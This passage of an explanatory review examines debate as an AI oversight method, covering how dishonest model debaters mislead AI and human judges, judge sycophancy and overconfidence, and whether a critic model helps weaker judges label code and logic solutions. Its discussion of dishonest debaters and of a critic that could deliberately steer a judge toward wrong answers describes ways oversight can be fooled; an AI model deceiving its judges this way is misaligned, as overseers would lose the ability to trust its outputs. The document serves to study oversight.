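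The same COVID-19 study also used models as judges. After debate, GPT-4o scored 69.8%, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%, and GPT-4o imitating the human participants scored 78.5%. The researchers don't report these models' scores before the debates, so we can't tell whether debate made any of them more or less accurate.

### Several judges instead of one

If judges abandon right answers at random, combining several judges' answers should cancel some of the mistakes. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it (p = .028). With each vote weighted by the person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Other participants discussed the debate with each other before giving a final answer, and they were no more accurate than they had been immediately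 after reading it.

For models, combining judges helped less. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigned a mixture of true and false beliefs, showed no significant gain from voting. When the researchers required them to agree on an answer, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Most of the drop came from panels in which two of the three judges held the true belief. Discussion led some of these panels to abandon the correct answer they had chosen after the debate, and their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. But discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven judges with varied personas, drawn from five models, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), perhaps because their members made different mistakes.

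### Do more capable judges lose more?

If all judges had the same correction and harm rates, the most accurate judge would lose the most accuracy, according to the break-even formula. The results were nearly the opposite for the eight models that Carro and colleagues tested without assigned beliefs. The three least accurate judges, all small open-weight models, lost the most accuracy. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, gained 3 points and never abandoned a right answer. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the weakest and strongest judges both lost accuracy, and one of the two in between gained.

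Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the capability gap between judge and debater is neither too small nor too large. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, while the small models were too weak to evaluate its arguments. GPT-5.2 is hard to fit into this account. It is a later and generally stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4, so its gap with the debaters was probably no larger, yet it gained accuracy. Human judges are also hard to fit in, because Carro and colleagues presume they had the largest gap. They call the idea tentative because they never varied the gap while holding other things constant.

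A generally strong model can also be weak at a particular task. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on producing reliable training problems for reasoning models, compares a debate system with a single GPT-5.2 judge on answer-only judging of 195 proposed solutions. The single judge was right about 73% of the time, but only 58 of the solutions were correct, so a judge that rejected every one would have scored 70%. The single judge accepted only about half of the correct solutions, which left it plenty of room to improve. The debate system was right between 87% and 89% of the time, but it made up to 25 model calls per solution instead of one, so some of the gain may be due to the extra computation.

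Knowing the answer and weighing arguments well are separate abilities that make a judge capable. Knowing the answer raises accuracy before the debate, which leaves fewer errors to correct. Weighing arguments well makes the judge more likely to accept a good correction and reject a bad one. Newer models tend to be better at both, and their skill with arguments can more than make up for having fewer errors to correct. People in these experiments knew little about the topics but weighed the arguments fairly well. The small models knew more but often sided with whichever argument came first. More knowledgeable judges should lose more accuracy after a debate only if they are no better at weighing arguments.

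The capable judges that lost accuracy were also judging models from their own developer. GPT-4 judged GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged another Claude model. After reading debates by that Claude model, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected only 18% of its errors, while the four commercial judges from other developers corrected between 30% and 63% of theirs. Models from one developer may have similar gaps in their knowledge, which would leave an honest debater with less new information to give the judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers could test this idea by having debaters from several developers argue the same questions before the same judges.

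The evidence that debate harms capable judges comes from older models that are much weaker than their replacements. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest judges that Carro and colleagues tested, together abandoned 2 of 352 right answers and corrected 19 of 44 errors. At those rates, debate would help any judge with a starting accuracy below about 99%. However, the questions concerned recorded facts that the models had probably seen in training, so a debater defending a falsehood often had to contradict something the judge remembered. A dishonest debater may do better when the judge has to work out the answer rather than recall it.

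## How does a dishonest debater mislead a judge who would have been right alone?

A judge that loses accuracy after a debate would have done better to keep its first answer. Such losses are puzzling because, in decision theory, an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free information. The conditions that result depends on help explain why judges lose accuracy.

### Why free information should not hurt

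I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a choice based on more evidence has an expected value at least as high as one based on less, provided the extra evidence costs nothing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, uses a bet on a racehorse to introduce the question of why more evidence is better. A bettor can estimate the horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Each estimate may be correct for the evidence behind it, but Good's result gives the bettor a reason to prefer the second.

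The same argument applies to a judge. Without the debate, the judge has to pick one answer. With it, the judge can pick the best answer for each way the debate might turn out. It can still give the same answer every time, so the best plan that uses the debate can't be worse than the best plan that doesn't. If *f*(*j*, *k*) is the probability that answer *j* is right and the debate turns out in way *k*, then

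Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

The left side is the judge's expected accuracy after reading the debate, and the right side is its expected accuracy without the debate. The two are equal if no possible debate would change the judge's choice.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the conditions under which a reasoner should not expect to do worse by looking at more evidence. The evidence must be free. Collecting it must not change the facts, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The reasoner must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule, and then choose the best option. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who is better off not looking at the evidence, because a captor is about to implant a mindworm that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever the evidence shows.

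Reading a debate doesn't change which answer is right, and an experiment that scores only accuracy doesn't penalize the time spent reading. So if debates lower a judge's accuracy over enough questions to rule out bad luck, the judge is giving the transcripts the wrong weight. One misleading debate is little evidence of this, since the theorem is about averages. The judge may not notice the problem, because the theorem uses the judge's own probabilities, so a judge that overrates debates expects them to improve its accuracy even when they lower it.

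The theorem holds even when a dishonest debater selects the evidence. A judge who knows that debaters choose their most persuasive points can take this into account, as a reader does with an advertisement.

### How far should a debate move the judge?

Suppose a judge answers 100 questions, is 90% sure of each answer and gets 90 right. It then reads a debate on each question. The side with the right answer comes across better in 70% of the debates, regardless of whether the judge's own answer was right. The judge's answer and the debate are then independent signals, and the questions divide as follows:

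| | Debate favours the judge's answer | Debate favours the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's answer is right | 63 | 27 |
| Judge's answer is wrong | 3 | 7 |

The debate favors the side opposing the judge's own answer on 34 questions, and the judge's answer is correct on 27 of them. After such a debate, the judge should lower its confidence from 90% to about 79% but keep its answer.

Now suppose the judge believes that debates favour the right answer 95% of the time. It gives its own answer a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the other answer a weight of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Its confidence in its own answer drops to 32%, so it switches. Switching on all 34 questions corrects 7 errors but makes 27 right answers wrong, so the judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

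If the debate and the judge's own view are independent signals, the judge should switch to the debate's answer only when the debate's accuracy is higher than the judge's confidence in its own answer. A debate that is right 70% of the time should overturn an answer the judge is 60% sure of, but not one it is 90% sure of. A judge that is 98% sure of 50 answers and 60% sure of another 50 gets 79 right alone, if its confidence is accurate. It would get 84 right by following the debate only on the uncertain questions, and 70 by following it on all of them. The debates contain useful information for this judge, but trusting them too much can still make it less accurate.

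In real debates, the debate's errors are unlikely to be independent of the judge's, especially when one model plays both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater may do badly on the same questions the judge gets wrong alone. Suppose the debate favours the right answer on 73% of the questions the judge gets right alone, but on only 43% of those it gets wrong. The debate still favours the right answer 70% of the time overall, but when it disagrees with the judge's own answer, the judge's confidence in that answer should now fall only to 85%.

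### Why assigned sides make a settled question look open

In an assigned debate, both answers get the same space, however weak one is. Kenton and colleagues limited every debater to 150 words a turn and told both sides to sound scholarly and assertive, so a confident tone in these debates is no sign that the speaker is right.

Outside such experiments, disagreement between experts usually does suggest that a question is hard. Suppose a judge gets 76 of 80 easy questions right and 14 of 20 hard ones. Experts who are free to give their own opinions disagree about 8 of the easy questions and 12 of the hard ones. If the judge is still right on 95% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, it would get about 16 of these 20 disputed questions right. Learning that the experts disagree should therefore lower the judge's confidence from 90% to 80%.

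In an assigned debate, the debaters disagree on all 100 questions because the experimenters told someone to argue for each wrong answer. Their disagreement is therefore not evidence that the judge is wrong, and the judge should stay 90% confident until it reads an argument that would be less likely if its answer were right than if it were wrong. A judge that treats the assigned opponent as a real dissenter lowers its confidence before reading any arguments.

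The judge's instructions may encourage this mistake. In their instructions for judging a debate, Kenton and colleagues describe participants "arguing over the correct answer" and don't mention that the sides were assigned. They tell the judge to choose "based on the evidence presented", whereas for direct answering they just ask for the correct answer. A judge that follows the debate instructions literally might set aside what it already knows. Researchers could test this by giving judges the same debates with different instructions.

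A dishonest debater can also make a wrong answer look well supported without inventing facts. In the debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, the dishonest debater cites the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. It then argues that the cystic duct must be part of the common bile duct, and therefore the same duct. The honest debater uses the same statement to show that the two ducts are separate. Since both cite relevant text, the judge has to notice that only one of the inferences is valid.

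### Did the honest debater fail, or did the judge?

To see why debates fail, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates on shared-information tasks in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles. The judge made a logical error in 11 of these, and the honest debater argued poorly in the other. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this.

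Debate assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. These failures show that the judge must also be able to recognise the refutation. In the logic puzzles, the judge had all the premises and could have checked a disputed step without special knowledge.

The other 12 debates were about TruthfulQA questions and failed for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to suit its answer. In two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The honest debater argued badly in two others, the judge made a logical error in one, and the last was impossible to settle without outside information.

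Gemini 1.5 Pro might have answered some of these 24 questions wrongly even without a debate. To find out how debates mislead judges, researchers would need to read the cases in which a judge started with the right answer and then abandoned it.

Khan and colleagues found a very different pattern when the source was hidden and the judges were people. Their judges gave 161 wrong verdicts in debates and consultancies. The researchers went through every error and recorded whatever had contributed to it, so one verdict could have several causes. The main causes in debates were:

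| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts in debates |
|---|---|
| Honest debater chose poor evidence | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't respond adequately to its opponent | 26% |
| Quotations couldn't easily establish the right answer | 26% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | 2% |

The honest debater often failed to quote a line from the story that proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim. In other cases, it repeated quotations from earlier rounds. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did.

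The two analyses differ in what the judge could see and in whether the judge was a person or a model, so we can't tell how much each difference matters. But the contrast makes sense, because a judge who hasn't read the story depends on the honest debater to find the evidence, while a judge looking at a logic puzzle already has everything it needs and goes wrong mainly by reasoning badly. Better debaters should reduce errors caused by missing evidence. They may do little about errors in reasoning, since the honest debaters in the logic puzzles had often made the right point already.

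### When the dishonest debater gives up

Experiments can make debate look safer than it is if the dishonest debater doesn't really try to win. On MMLU, for example, models playing that role conceded. Khan and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards honesty, and rewriting the instructions didn't solve the problem.

Concessions were rarer on QuALITY, but they affected an extra 3% of the questions when the team reworded a small part of the consultant's instructions.

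If the dishonest debater sometimes concedes, debate can seem to make a judge more accurate even when the debater's false arguments make the judge less accurate. Suppose a judge scores 80% alone. The dishonest debater concedes in 30% of the debates, and the judge gets all of those right but scores 75% on the rest. The judge's overall score is 82.5%, an apparent gain of 2.5 points. Against a debater that never conceded, the same judge might score 75%, a loss of 5 points. The true loss could be smaller, because debaters probably concede most often on easy questions, where a capable judge would resist a false argument.

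If a dishonest debater always gives up, the judge is 100% accurate. As Khan and colleagues point out, this is useless when neither people nor the model knows the right answer. It also gives no information about a model that is willing to deceive, the kind a supervisor most needs to guard against.

In the instructions for private planning, Kenton and colleagues told debaters that it was important not to concede. In one transcript, a debater vigorously defends a clearly wrong answer by attacking the premises of the question. Kenton and colleagues still warn that honesty training may have weakened the dishonest debaters, and they suggest repeating the experiments with models trained only to be helpful. A simpler precaution is to count the concessions and report the judge's accuracy separately for debates without them.

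### How easily do arguments sway AI judges?

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much an AI judge's verdict depends on who argues the case. The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups then decided cases in which two different models argued against each other. Most of the set-ups came in pairs that used the same model, one with more reasoning and one with less.

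Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so it would have won about half the time if argument quality had made no difference. Instead, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge, and over 90% in the most one-sided pairing.

Some of this influence may be legitimate, since a better advocate may make better legal points. Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocate models argue against copies of themselves, with only one copy seeing a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, but took only 51% to 68% of the wins. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o the weakest advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who also compared pairs of arguments did. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, however, so their ratings aren't a firm standard for judging the models.

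A judge can also seem hard to persuade because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5 Nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by the advocate's skill, but reversing the order of the parties changed its verdict in 58% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11%. Some of that may be ordinary variation, since it departed from its usual verdict in 8% to 11% of trials with no arguments.

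In a separate test, each judge first decided a case without hearing any arguments. It then read one argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had rejected. In one version, the judge saw the argument without its earlier answer, and in the other it saw both as part of a conversation. The table shows how often six of the larger and smaller models switched sides, with ranges covering two versions or reasoning settings of each:

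| Judge | Argument only | Argument and its own first answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29–44% | 75–88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81–93% | 65–69% |

The judge always received an argument against its own verdict, so receiving one was no evidence that the verdict was wrong. Even so, Qwen3-32B switched in at least 81% of cases after reading only that argument. It would probably have switched just as readily if it had started with the opposite verdict.

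These cases have no agreed right answer, so the experiment measures whether a judge changes its answer, but not whether the change is a mistake. Suttle and Lillis chose hard cases because they expect a competent judge to answer a straightforward question correctly whatever the parties argue. The experiment by Carro and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because its questions did have right answers and Claude Sonnet 4 still abandoned its correct answer on 17 of the 162 questions it had initially got right.

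### Do the proposed remedies work?

Seeing its own first answer can make a judge either harder or easier to sway. In the table above, it made GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B less likely to switch answers, but it made the Claude models 31 to 59 percentage points more likely to switch. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with its user, because the opposing argument comes from the user in the conversation. They think a debate largely removes this problem, since the judge hears from two sides and has no single user's view to adopt. However, they tested first answers only with one-sided arguments, so we don't know whether a first answer would make a judge less likely to switch when reading a debate.

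Discarding low-confidence verdicts worked well for the human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. The discarded verdicts must have been about 77% accurate, so the supervisor gives up many right answers and needs another way to settle the other 35% of the questions.

Filtering verdicts by confidence is less useful because model judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed when the experimenters swapped the answers. The filter would also have removed few of Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes.

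Combining several judges' verdicts can raise accuracy, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them make. When Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on the same question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. For GPT-4-Turbo, three votes gave the full benefit of voting in debates, while in consultancy voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point.

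Judging each debate with the answers in both orders can expose a judge that always favours the first speaker. But it has a similar limit, because a false argument can still persuade the judge in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy.

Giving the honest debater more turns may not help if it has already named the flaw. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Asking the judge to reason in writing didn't reliably help either, but they asked it to consider the strengths and weaknesses of the debaters' arguments, not to solve the problem itself or check each disputed step against the premises. Asking for either of those might work better with a judge that makes logical errors.

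Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 examples from debates between people. Its accuracy improved when they trained it to predict the correct answer, but fell when they trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. As in the self-play study, the judge hadn't read the stories. A capable judge would also need examples that teach it when to keep its first answer, including debates in which the wrong side argues better.

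**Weighing the debate outside the judge.** The worked example suggests another remedy, which none of these experiments tested. A supervisor could record the judge's direct answer and confidence in a separate run, so that the debate can't affect them. Using questions with known answers, the supervisor could then measure how often the judge's verdict after a debate is right when it contradicts a direct answer given with that level of confidence, and accept the new verdict only if that is more than half the time. In the example, the new verdict would be right on only 7 of the 34 disputed questions, so the supervisor would keep the direct answers and their 90% accuracy. The rates would have to be measured with debaters that were trying to win, because a judge that has practised on debaters who concede will look more reliable than it is.

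## When does a critic add to what the judge can do alone?

An opponent assigned to disagree has to attack right answers as well as wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues tested a critic that was free to agree. In their experiments, a proposer model solves a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution, decides whether it is correct and gives reasons. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect.

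The code problems were 976 competitive-programming tasks, each requiring a program that passes hidden tests. The logic puzzles were the 120 problems of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from example grids and use it to produce a new grid exactly.

### What counts as the judge alone

These tasks have no answer options, so the fair baseline is answer-only judging, in which the judge assesses a solution with no help. The judge's own solve rate is not a substitute, because solving a problem and checking a solution are different skills. Opus 4.5 solved 29% of the logic puzzles but labelled 63% of Opus 4.6's solutions correctly. Answer-only judging is also the simplest way to use a model to assign rewards.

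Elasky and colleagues compared answer-only judging with three other arrangements. In the first, open consultancy, the proposer also writes speeches defending its solution. In the second, the judge sees the solution and the critic's opening statement. The third is the full debate, with rebuttals.

### Scoring with macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy because they expected consultancy to make judges agree more readily, which accuracy rewards when most solutions are correct. About 61% of Opus 4.6's solutions were correct, so a judge with no skill could have reached 61% accuracy by accepting every one.

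The score starts with a separate F1 for each label:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the label "correct", a hit is a correct solution that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong one that it accepts, and a miss is a correct one that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect".

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 65 of those and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Its F1 is 130/155, or 0.84, for "correct" and 20/45, or 0.44, for "incorrect". Its macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.64. A judge that accepts all 100 solutions has F1 scores of 0.82 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. The two judges' accuracies are 75% and 70%, a difference of only 5 points.

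### Results on code, logic and mathematics

The May 2026 paper reports five pairings of a debater with a judge. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 on three of them, though one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no detectable difference on the other two. The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), updated in June 2026, adds three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics. The macro-F1 scores for all eight were:

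| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
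| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, and by that comparison debate helped on five pairings. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, debate scored 15 to 19 points higher on three pairings and 5 points higher on one. On three others, the two scores were within a point. With Qwen3-4B judging mathematics, debate scored 5 points lower.

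In the gpt-oss result on mathematics, the critic only offset the loss caused by the proposer's speeches. The judge scored 0.750 from the answer alone, 0.682 after hearing only the proposer defend it (consultancy), and 0.746 when a critic joined in. Adding the critic therefore appears to gain 6 points if consultancy is the baseline, but not if the judge alone is. Consultancy lowered the score on all three mathematics pairings, by 7 to 11 points. In transcripts from the less capable models, the team found that it led judges to agree wrongly far more often than the other formats did.

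Mathematics may also be a poor test of a critic. The May paper excluded it because models often reach the right final number through faulty reasoning, and the experimenters grade only the number. A critic that correctly points out the faulty step then pushes the judge to reject an answer that is graded as correct. Elasky and colleagues found the same problem on olympiad questions published too recently for the models to have memorised.

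### Which mistakes the critic prevents

A judge can accept a wrong solution or reject a right one. For the three pairings with large gains, the two kinds of mistake made up these percentages of all verdicts:

| Judge | Mistake | Answer only | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Accepts a wrong solution | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| | Rejects a right solution | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
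| Opus 4.5 | Accepts a wrong solution | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 |
| | Rejects a right solution | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Accepts a wrong solution | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| | Rejects a right solution | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

On the logic puzzles, the proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise a correct rule but also made wrong rules more convincing. Adding a critic undid much of that harm. Elasky and colleagues emphasise that, compared with consultancy, debate mainly stops judges from accepting wrong solutions, the more harmful mistake when the labels are used as rewards.

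The comparison with answer-only judging is less favourable for Opus 4.5. Working alone, it rejected many correct solutions that it could not have produced itself. With debate, it corrected nearly all of those mistakes but accepted slightly more wrong solutions. Its whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct solutions, which is a less harmful mistake than accepting wrong ones.

### The critic has to know more than the judge

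Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. One is that the critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the unaided judge can. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them is not enough, since this was true of the debater in all five original pairings, including the two without gains.

They measured the critic's advantage in macro-F1, but accuracy, calculated here from their published error rates, shows the same pattern:

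| Judge | Task | Judge, answer only | Critic's own verdicts | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 76% | 91% | 92% |
| Opus 4.5 | Logic | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83% | 80% | 83% |

After a debate, every judge scored within about 3 points of its critic, so a supervisor could have gotten nearly the same labels from the critic alone. The judge is needed only if the critic might be untrustworthy, a case these experiments did not test.

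The critic's contribution shrinks as the judge improves. Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen code transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which was also the debaters' model. It scored 0.801 when it saw only the answer, compared with 0.661 for the smaller judge, but both scored about 0.847 after reading the critic's opening. The gain from the critic fell from 18.5 points to 4.6, which was still significant (p = 0.002). Gemini 1.5 Pro had lost accuracy when judging copies of itself that argued for assigned answers. A critic that can agree with a right answer gives the judge less reason to abandon it, although the models and tasks also differed.

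The critic's measured gain also depends on how the judge's prompt is worded. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example through the code. Without these and similar instructions, the smaller Qwen judge's answer-only score rose from 0.661 to 0.746, while its score with the critic's opening barely changed. The critic's gain over answer-only judging fell to 10 points, and debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7. Part of the original gain therefore arose because that prompt had lowered the judge's score when it had no critic. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all four arrangements, partly because that judge more often returned verdicts the software couldn't read.

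### The judge has to check what the critic says

The other proposed condition is that the judge treats a criticism as a claim to test. In one programming task, the input is a number of nodes *n* and a target *s*, and the program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program ruled out only targets below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. On its own, the judge tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

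The gpt-oss judge failed to do this on another task. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, but the correct output was 1. The critic identified the failing input, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge replied with a table that showed the program handling zero as a special case. The program contained no such case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common each behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that gained from debate had checked in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the arrangement. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No person verified Claude Opus's ratings, so the large drops are better evidence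 than the exact rates.

The June update casts doubt on how much this checking protects the judge. It reports the judge's recall, meaning the share of cases it labels correctly, separately for questions on which the critic was right and wrong:

| Judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Qwen3.5-35B had the largest drop, although the reviewer found that it nearly always checked. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that careful checking separates the judges that gain from those that don't. Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges are probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite being told to verify solutions themselves.

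Some of the drop must reflect difficulty, because the questions a critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. A fairer test would score the same judge on those questions when it sees the answer without the critique. A score well above 0.466 would mean that the critic was misleading the judge, while a similar score would mean that the questions were simply hard.

Critics also objected to correct solutions more often on code than on logic puzzles, in 3% to 11% of cases compared with fewer than 2%. On code, this was often because the critic had traced the program wrongly. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a judge can easily test a false claim about a grid against the examples, while a false trace of a program looks plausible to a judge that can't run it.

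### Rebuttals add little

In the three original pairings with gains, judges gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. Rebuttals changed more verdicts for Qwen3-4B on code, moving 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but did not make the judge more accurate overall. On mathematics, its macro-F1 was 5 points lower with rebuttals than without.

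Leaving out the rebuttals also saves money. On the Qwen code tasks, a full debate cost about 5.9 cents, the critic's opening plus a verdict cost 2.1 cents, and answer-only judging cost 1.6 cents. The critic's opening therefore cost less than a second vote from the judge would have. When a second consultant was used instead of a critic, with both proposers independently defending their own solutions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did not improve significantly, and Qwen3-4B did worse.

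These results cover only the labelling of finished answers. Critics may have a separate use in training. In Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, adding a critic reduced overfitting to a weak judge on some tasks.

### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

Julian Michael, who led the experiments with human debaters and hidden stories, raised two objections in a comment on the post. One was that debate might score higher on macro-F1 because it makes judges more balanced, not more accurate. Suppose half of all solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. A judge that accepts half of them gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% gets about 0.40. (Michael's figure of 0.18 for the second judge is close to its score on the "incorrect" label alone.) If consultancy makes judges accept more often, debate could score 10 points higher even though both judges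 are guessing.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that a random guesser gets its highest macro-F1 when it uses each label as often as that label is true. Macro-F1 therefore depends on how often a classifier uses each label as well as on its skill.

Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating how much of the gap this effect could explain. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted 79.0% of code solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy, while 73.7% of the solutions were correct. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference that accounts for about 1 of the 14 points.

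They also recalculated the results with measures that don't have this problem. Youden's J is the share of right solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions it accepts. It is 0 for any judge that guesses at random, however often it accepts a solution. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, and equals (J + 1)/2.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends these measures for choosing AI judges. It shows that when a judge is used to compare two models' success rates, the measured difference is J times the true one. Elasky and colleagues' error rates imply a J of about 0.34 for the Qwen judge on code after consultancy and 0.62 after debate. A true lead of 10 percentage points would therefore be measured as 3.4 points after consultancy and 6.2 after debate.

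The gains from debate over consultancy, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Code | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | +5.8 |
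| Maths | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +2.3 |

The same five pairings show significant gains on both measures, and on Youden's J, where each gain is twice the gain in balanced accuracy. The reply therefore answers the objection for consultancy. It doesn't cover answer-only judging, but the published error rates for the five original pairings make that comparison possible. Balanced accuracy is 13 to 17 points higher with debate than with answer-only judging on the three pairings with large gains, and the difference is within a point of zero on the other two, so the choice of measure explains very little of the result.

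### Is a critic that may agree an adversary?

Michael also objected that this arrangement "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", a grading system with an extra step. Michael thinks research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case, in which a debater tries to convince the judge of something false.

Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial. They left the critic free to agree with the proposer to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, since neither arrangement forces a model to defend an answer it rejects. They plan to train models both in a zero-sum game and in one where the proposer and critic can win or lose together. In the second game, the models would get no reward for agreeing, and a penalty if they agreed on a wrong answer.

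The objection limits what the results can show about safety. The critics in these experiments were trying to be right, so their errors were unintentional. A critic that wanted a wrong solution accepted could agree with it, and the judge would then hear no opposition. An assigned opponent would object to the wrong solution, but would also object to right ones. The low recall scores when the critic was wrong suggest that these judges would be poorly protected against a critic that chose its errors deliberately.

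### How far the results reach

Five pairings, or eight with mathematics, are too few to establish either condition. The three original pairings with gains also used the most capable models, and neither condition held in the two without gains, so it is impossible to tell from these data which condition matters more, or whether both simply reflect general capability. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and call the critic's advantage a hypothesis.

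The estimates are also imprecise. With only 120 logic puzzles, the gain over consultancy could be from 6 to 23 points for Gemini and from 6 to 26 for Opus. The two pairings without measured gains could still have a real benefit of up to 3 to 5 points. In every pairing, the critic and the judge came from the same developer, so they may have tended to miss the same errors.

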